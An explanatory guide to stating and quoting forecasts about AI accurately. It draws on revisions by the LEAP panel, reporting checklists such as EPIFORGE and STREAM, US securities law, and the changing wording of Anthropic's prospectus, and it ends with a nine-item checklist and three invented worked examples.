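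The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 are an example of a recorded revision. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question after nine months and published both sets of answers. It compared only people who had answered both times, so changes in membership couldn't explain the revision. On the ten-level scale of technologies, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

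Corrections to results need the same treatment. Epoch AI changed a 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%, and a note under the table gives both numbers. But the appendix still used the old one, so a reader who started there would have copied a figure that Epoch AI had already replaced. The surviving first copy of the LEAP report, which contains the "23% chance", has a release date on the title page but no version number, and nothing on that page would lead a reader to look for a corrected copy.

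### Expired forecasts

A writer can also mislead people by copying a forecast exactly but presenting it as open after the event has happened. "Experts give AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040" was accurate in 2025. Repeating it in December 2026 makes an achievement that has already happened sound uncertain.

Forecasting sites can cause this mistake because a question may stay open long after the news. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the September announcement alone doesn't settle it. On the same site, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38% in November 2025. That number was the chance that AI, rather than people, would solve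 the next problem, not the chance of a solution by some date.

Before citing an old forecast, a writer should therefore check both whether the event has happened and whether the question has formally closed. For the LEAP forecast, an accurate sentence would be:

In mid-2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, but the forecast cannot be scored until the Clay Mathematics Institute reports that somebody has solved a problem.

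Forecasts that fail expire as well. Anyone who quotes Amodei's "three to six months" today should add that the period ended in September 2025.

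## What should a complete forecast statement contain?

Existing disclosure rules in epidemiology, AI testing and securities law each cover part of what a forecast about AI should contain. The closest match is EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist for epidemic forecasts published in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson et al., 2021). It gave epidemic forecasts their first reporting standard, something clinical trials have had since CONSORT in the 1990s.

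### Nineteen items for epidemic forecasts

The team used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposed items, see how the group answered and then rate the items again. It consulted people who build epidemic models and people who use the results. The final checklist has 19 items, and the first is to identify the work as a forecast or prediction in the title or abstract.

Most of the others concern the target, data and method. Authors should define what they are forecasting, give the forecast horizon and justify its length. They should describe the model and its assumptions, and publish the data and code or explain why they can't. They should also say whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards from old data. Forecasting afterwards is much easier because the forecaster may already know the answer. Where possible, they should compare their model's accuracy with another model's.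 They should summarize the results in plain language, including the uncertainty, and give any published data a version number with a date.

EPIFORGE covers only reporting, so a poor forecast can satisfy every item. There is little direct evidence on whether authors follow it. *An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA* (Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) examined 136 papers and found that 25% did not evaluate their performance, 36% stated no limitations and half expressed no uncertainty. It recommended EPIFORGE as a remedy. Its figures support the need for a checklist but don't measure whether EPIFORGE works.

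The CONSORT checklist has a longer record. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner et al., 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. A checklist for AI forecasts would probably help a little, and more if publishers required it.

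### A standard for tests of present ability

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It includes a three-page template because companies write these reports under time pressure.

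STREAM's questions fall into six groups: which threat a test is relevant to, how the developers built and scored the test, how they got the model to do its best, how the model performed, how people or another baseline performed, and what the developers concluded. If a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give it to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party instead.

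Two questions in the last group are useful for forecasts. The first is what evidence would prove the conclusions false, and whether the developers registered that in advance. The second is whether the report includes predictions about near-future performance.

But the checklist has no item for the forecast horizon, conditions, probability or earlier versions of such a prediction, which readers would need to check it. This makes sense for a standard about what a model can do now. However, a company could still satisfy the item on predictions with "we expect further improvement", from which readers would learn almost nothing.

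### What US law protects

Shareholders sometimes sue American companies whose forecasts about sales or products turn out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour" from some of these lawsuits if they label a statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. Even without such warnings, the shareholders lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

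A warning has to be specific to be meaningful. Investors can learn what to watch from "We will miss this date if our supplier's new chip is late, as its last two were," but not from "Our technology may not develop as expected," which would fit any company in any year.

The safe harbour does not protect statements of present fact. A federal appeals court held in *In re Quality Systems* (2017) that this is true even when a company mixes facts and forecasts in the same statement. If a company says "Our robot passed its safety tests and will go on sale in June", the safe harbour can therefore protect the claim about the sale date but not the claim about the tests.

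A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. The same court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company on this ground in *In re Alphabet* (2021), because the company had warned in general terms about security failures without disclosing one it had already discovered. Even a sincere opinion in a share prospectus can mislead, the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

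The case of Delphia, an investment adviser, shows the difference between stating a plan for AI and stating a fact. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Delphia told the public between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, although it did not have the abilities it claimed. In March 2024 Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. If Delphia had said that it planned to use clients' data this way, the statement might have been true.

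These rules are a poor model in some respects, because a forecaster can comply with them and still mislead people. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, and the Act creates no duty to update a forecast. Some courts have also read the Act as protecting a forecast that the speaker knew to be false, if the warnings were good enough.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, such as the one covered by Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions and finds that the wording changed twice in about two weeks.

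| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one in time, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It has determined that "we have met this threshold", because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The first change replaced a statement that a failure might happen with an admission that it had happened. A lawyer who had read the Alphabet decision would probably advise that change.

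The second change is harder to interpret. "Have met" sounds like a finding, but Anthropic wrote that it had not relied on its observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Both statements can be true because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without significant help from AI, when automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubled progress means two years' progress in one, so if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies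 it by 81, not 18.

A company therefore meets the threshold on the day it forecasts the doubling. This rule makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for them would adopt its safeguards late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. Zinner points out that Anthropic disclosed neither the models behind its expectation nor the size and timing of the speed-up. METR also listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

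Other people have made different claims about the same threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public report on progress up to October that Anthropic had already crossed it. About the models of mid-July, METR thought a crossing plausible, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against it. "Anthropic has crossed its acceleration threshold" could refer to any of these. A better sentence about the prospectus would be:

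> On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

The prospectus does have one advantage over most forecasts. The SEC keeps every version in public, so anyone can see what changed.

### Nine items for an AI forecast

The checklist below is based on these rules and on problems that real AI forecasts have had. A full report needs all nine items, but shorter versions can leave some out.

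| Item | Full report | Paragraph | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Who made the forecast, and on what day | Both | The forecaster |
| Target and test | The event, the data source and who decides unclear cases | The event and how to measure it | The event, no broader than the test |
| Forecast horizon | The last day that counts | The date | The year |
| Conditions | Each condition, its probability, and the forecast if it fails | Any that clearly changes the number | Any whose removal would make the headline false |
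| Method and data | The model or survey, the versions of the data, and which inputs are guesses | A phrase, such as "a survey of 60 researchers" | Not needed |
| Probability or range | Several points on the distribution, and the source of the uncertainty | A number or range | A number, or a word that fits it |
| Earlier versions | Each older forecast, with the reason for the change | The last one, if the change is the news | Not needed |
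| Interests | Employers, funders and shareholdings | Any direct stake | Not needed if the forecaster's name makes it obvious |
| What would change the forecast | The evidence, and how far it would move the number | Optional | Not needed |

Costa offers five questions about method that suit any forecast from test scores. Has the forecaster defined what the test should measure? Do enough systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome? Has the forecaster linked old and new versions of a test, or just joined their scores? Does the record include how much computing power and what tools each model had? Does the stated uncertainty account for several results coming from the same source?

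Disclosing an interest doesn't show how it might affect a forecast. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million of the company's own shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Claiming fast progress might attract buyers, but warning of loss of control over AI might put them off or invite regulation. Readers should know about the sale without assuming that it explains the forecast.

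The last item also lets readers check a forecaster's arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance, and would lower that to 35% if the next big model disappoints. If the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of disappointment, the forecast after a good result, *x*, has to satisfy

0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75*x* = 0.60,

which makes *x* about 68%. A forecaster who would stay at 60% after a good result has contradicted themselves, and should change at least one of the numbers.

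### Three forecasts in full

The three forecasts below are invented, along with the people and organisations who make them.

| Item | Capability | Jobs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Larch Group, 1 December 2026 | Economist Ines Marlow, 15 November 2026 | 60 of 240 security researchers invited by the Tidewater Institute, September 2026 |
| Target and test | METR reports a task time horizon of at least 167 hours, at 50% success, for a public model | Change in the number of US paralegals since May 2025, in official statistics | A cyberattack run mostly by AI agents stops a G20 country's main card network for 24 hours; three named investigators decide |
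| Forecast horizon | 31 December 2027 | May 2031 | 31 December 2030 |
| Conditions | 65% if no law limits training runs, 15% if one does; 90% chance of no such law | None | 10% without new security rules for card networks, 4% with them |
| Method and data | Trend in METR's results since 2024 | Work diaries of 300 paralegals, and past cases of office automation | One survey, with no model behind it |
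| Probability or range | 60% overall | Median: 15% fall. 80% range: 35% fall to 5% rise | Median 10% without new rules; middle half of answers 3% to 25% |
| Earlier versions | 40% in June 2026, raised after METR's November results | None | 6% in 2025, but the question was different |
| Interests | One author advises an AI company | A legal software company paid for the research | 22 of the 60 work for security firms |
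| What would change the forecast | A flagship model below 60 hours by June 2027 would lower it to 35% | More job adverts for paralegals in 2027 would move it towards no change | A successful AI-run attack on a large bank would raise it |

**The capability.** A careless writer might report the first forecast like this:

> AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work by next year.

A headline could say:

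> AI will probably pass half of month-long technical tests by end of 2027, Larch Group forecasts

And a paragraph:

> On 1 December 2026, the Larch Group gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, a public AI model will succeed about half the time at self-contained technical tasks that take a skilled person a month of working hours. The forecast extends the trend in METR's test results. The chance would be 65% if no law limited the training of large models. One author advises an AI company.

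"Will be able to" became "will probably" because the forecast gives only a 60% probability. "A programmer's work" became "technical tests" because the tasks don't involve colleagues, meetings or unclear goals. Even the headline keeps the success rate, because readers would otherwise assume the model nearly always succeeds. "Next year" became a date, which will still be correct when somebody copies the sentence in 2027. The headline can omit the condition because "probably" fits both the overall 60% and the conditional 65%.

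**The jobs.** The second faulty sentence is:

> AI will destroy 40% of paralegal jobs within five years, study finds.

The 40% comes from Marlow's estimate, using the diaries, of how much of paralegals' working time AI could already take over. It is not a forecast of job losses. A better headline is:

> Economist expects about 15% fewer US paralegals by 2031

The paragraph can give both numbers:

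> Ines Marlow, an economist, forecast in November 2026 that the United States will have about 15% fewer paralegals in May 2031 than in May 2025, with an 80% chance that the change will be between a 35% fall and a 5% rise. The forecast includes changes from any cause, including recessions. Marlow separately estimates that AI could already do the tasks that take up 40% of paralegals' working hours. A company that sells legal software paid for the research.

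The new headline uses "expects" instead of "finds" because nobody can have observed employment in 2031. It doesn't mention AI because the 15% includes job losses from other causes. An editor who wants AI in the headline could use the estimate instead: "AI could do 40% of paralegals' working hours, economist estimates". That claim is about the present, so it shouldn't be dated 2031.

**The risk.** The third faulty sentence is:

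> Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will bring down the banking system.

As a headline:

> Security researchers see 10% risk of AI-run card network shutdown by 2030 without new rules

As a paragraph:

> In a September 2026 survey by the Tidewater Institute, the median security researcher gave a 10% chance that a cyberattack run mostly by AI agents will shut down a G20 country's main card network for a day by the end of 2030, if governments add no new security rules. With new rules, the median was 4%. Of the 240 researchers invited, 60 replied, and 22 of those work for security firms.

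A day without card payments would be serious but far from the end of banking, so the event had to be described more narrowly to match the test. This headline has to keep the condition "without new rules", because the risk with new rules is less than half as high. The survey didn't ask how likely new rules are, so a writer can't calculate an overall probability without guessing. "Experts say there is" was changed to "researchers see" to present the 10% as the researchers' opinion. The paragraph mentions the 180 missing researchers because they may think differently.

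### Rules for quoting a forecast

A person or a language model that quotes someone else's forecast can avoid most of these errors by following a few rules:

- Keep the tense. "Could do" describes an ability and "will do" a future event, and neither means "does".
- Keep the condition, or use the forecaster's overall probability if there is one.
- Keep the date of the forecast, and turn "within five years" into a calendar year.
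- Name the forecaster. "Experts" hides whether the number came from one person, a panel or a company selling the product.
- Write "forecasts", "expects" or "estimates". "Found" and "shows" are for observations.
- Look for a later version, and check whether the date has passed or the event has happened.

The first version of a claim in a news story is rarely the most detailed, so anyone who quotes the story should look for the fullest one. The AP story about METR's estimate, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), leaves the kind of task out of its opening line but mentions "well specified tasks" further down.

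A short forecast can still state its condition, method, target and period. The subtitle of Cotra's post does this in 11 words: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Someone quoting it would only need to add Cotra's name and replace "within a year" with "by November 2027".

Language models need some extra care. A model may have learned a forecast during training and not know that its author has since revised it, so it should give the date of its source and search for a newer one. Simply asking for accuracy made summaries broader in most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so a more specific instruction is probably safer:

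A complete forecast statement should name the forecaster and give the date of the forecast, the event, the deadline, the condition and the probability, with "not stated" for anything the source does not give.

The last sentence gives the model an acceptable answer when a detail is missing, which may stop it from inventing that detail. If "not stated" appears four times in the output, the original forecast was probably too vague to quote.

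### Will anyone read it?

Most people won't read a forecast with nine items, and readers of a long document can miss an important condition as if it had been left out. There is good reason, then, to put the essential parts in the headline and first paragraph. Budescu's experiments support this, since readers understood probability words much better when the numbers were in the sentence than when they were in a table beside it.

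The full version of a forecast is for the few people who check, because nobody can correct a bad summary without a detailed original. Hardly any investors will compare three drafts of a paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus, but Zinner did, and other readers can now learn about the change from a short article.

### Do caveats weaken a warning?

Some caveats make a warning less persuasive, especially a string of "may", "might" and "possibly". A number can be more alarming than those words. Few people would board a lift with a 10% chance of falling, although many would ignore a sign saying that it "may" fall. People who fear a disaster can therefore write "a 10% chance, if governments add no new rules" without necessarily weakening their warning.

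Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that people can use numerical estimates of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked volunteers to decide whether to pay for salting roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Compared with volunteers who saw only a temperature, those who saw the uncertainty more often took precautions when they should have and avoided unnecessary ones. They also trusted the forecasts more. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty worked best.

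Salting a road is cheap and done repeatedly, so the result may not apply to a single catastrophe. It still suggests starting a warning with the recommended action and then giving the probability. "Card networks should test their backup systems this year, because researchers see a 10% risk of an AI-run shutdown by 2030 without new rules" is urgent and complete. Exaggeration may get more attention once, but if the disaster doesn't happen, the next warning is easier to dismiss.

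### Do planners need probabilities at all?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as precise dates to plan around. They also think that safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do and that help for workers should respond to changes in the labour market, while investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

This is good advice for deciding what kinds of plans to make. But planners can't prepare equally for everything, and choosing which scenarios are "plausible" requires a rough judgement of probability. A scenario with a 20% chance of happening by 2028 deserves money sooner than an equally harmful one with a 1% chance.

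Scenarios also need several items from the checklist. For example, an event meant to make officials change a plan needs a test agreed in advance. Sarma and colleagues' case for urgency also depends on a forecast horizon. They write that if AGI arrives within one to four years, governments will have to compress much of their preparation or may be too late. A planner can start with the scenario, add a rough probability and a date, and write down what evidence would change either.
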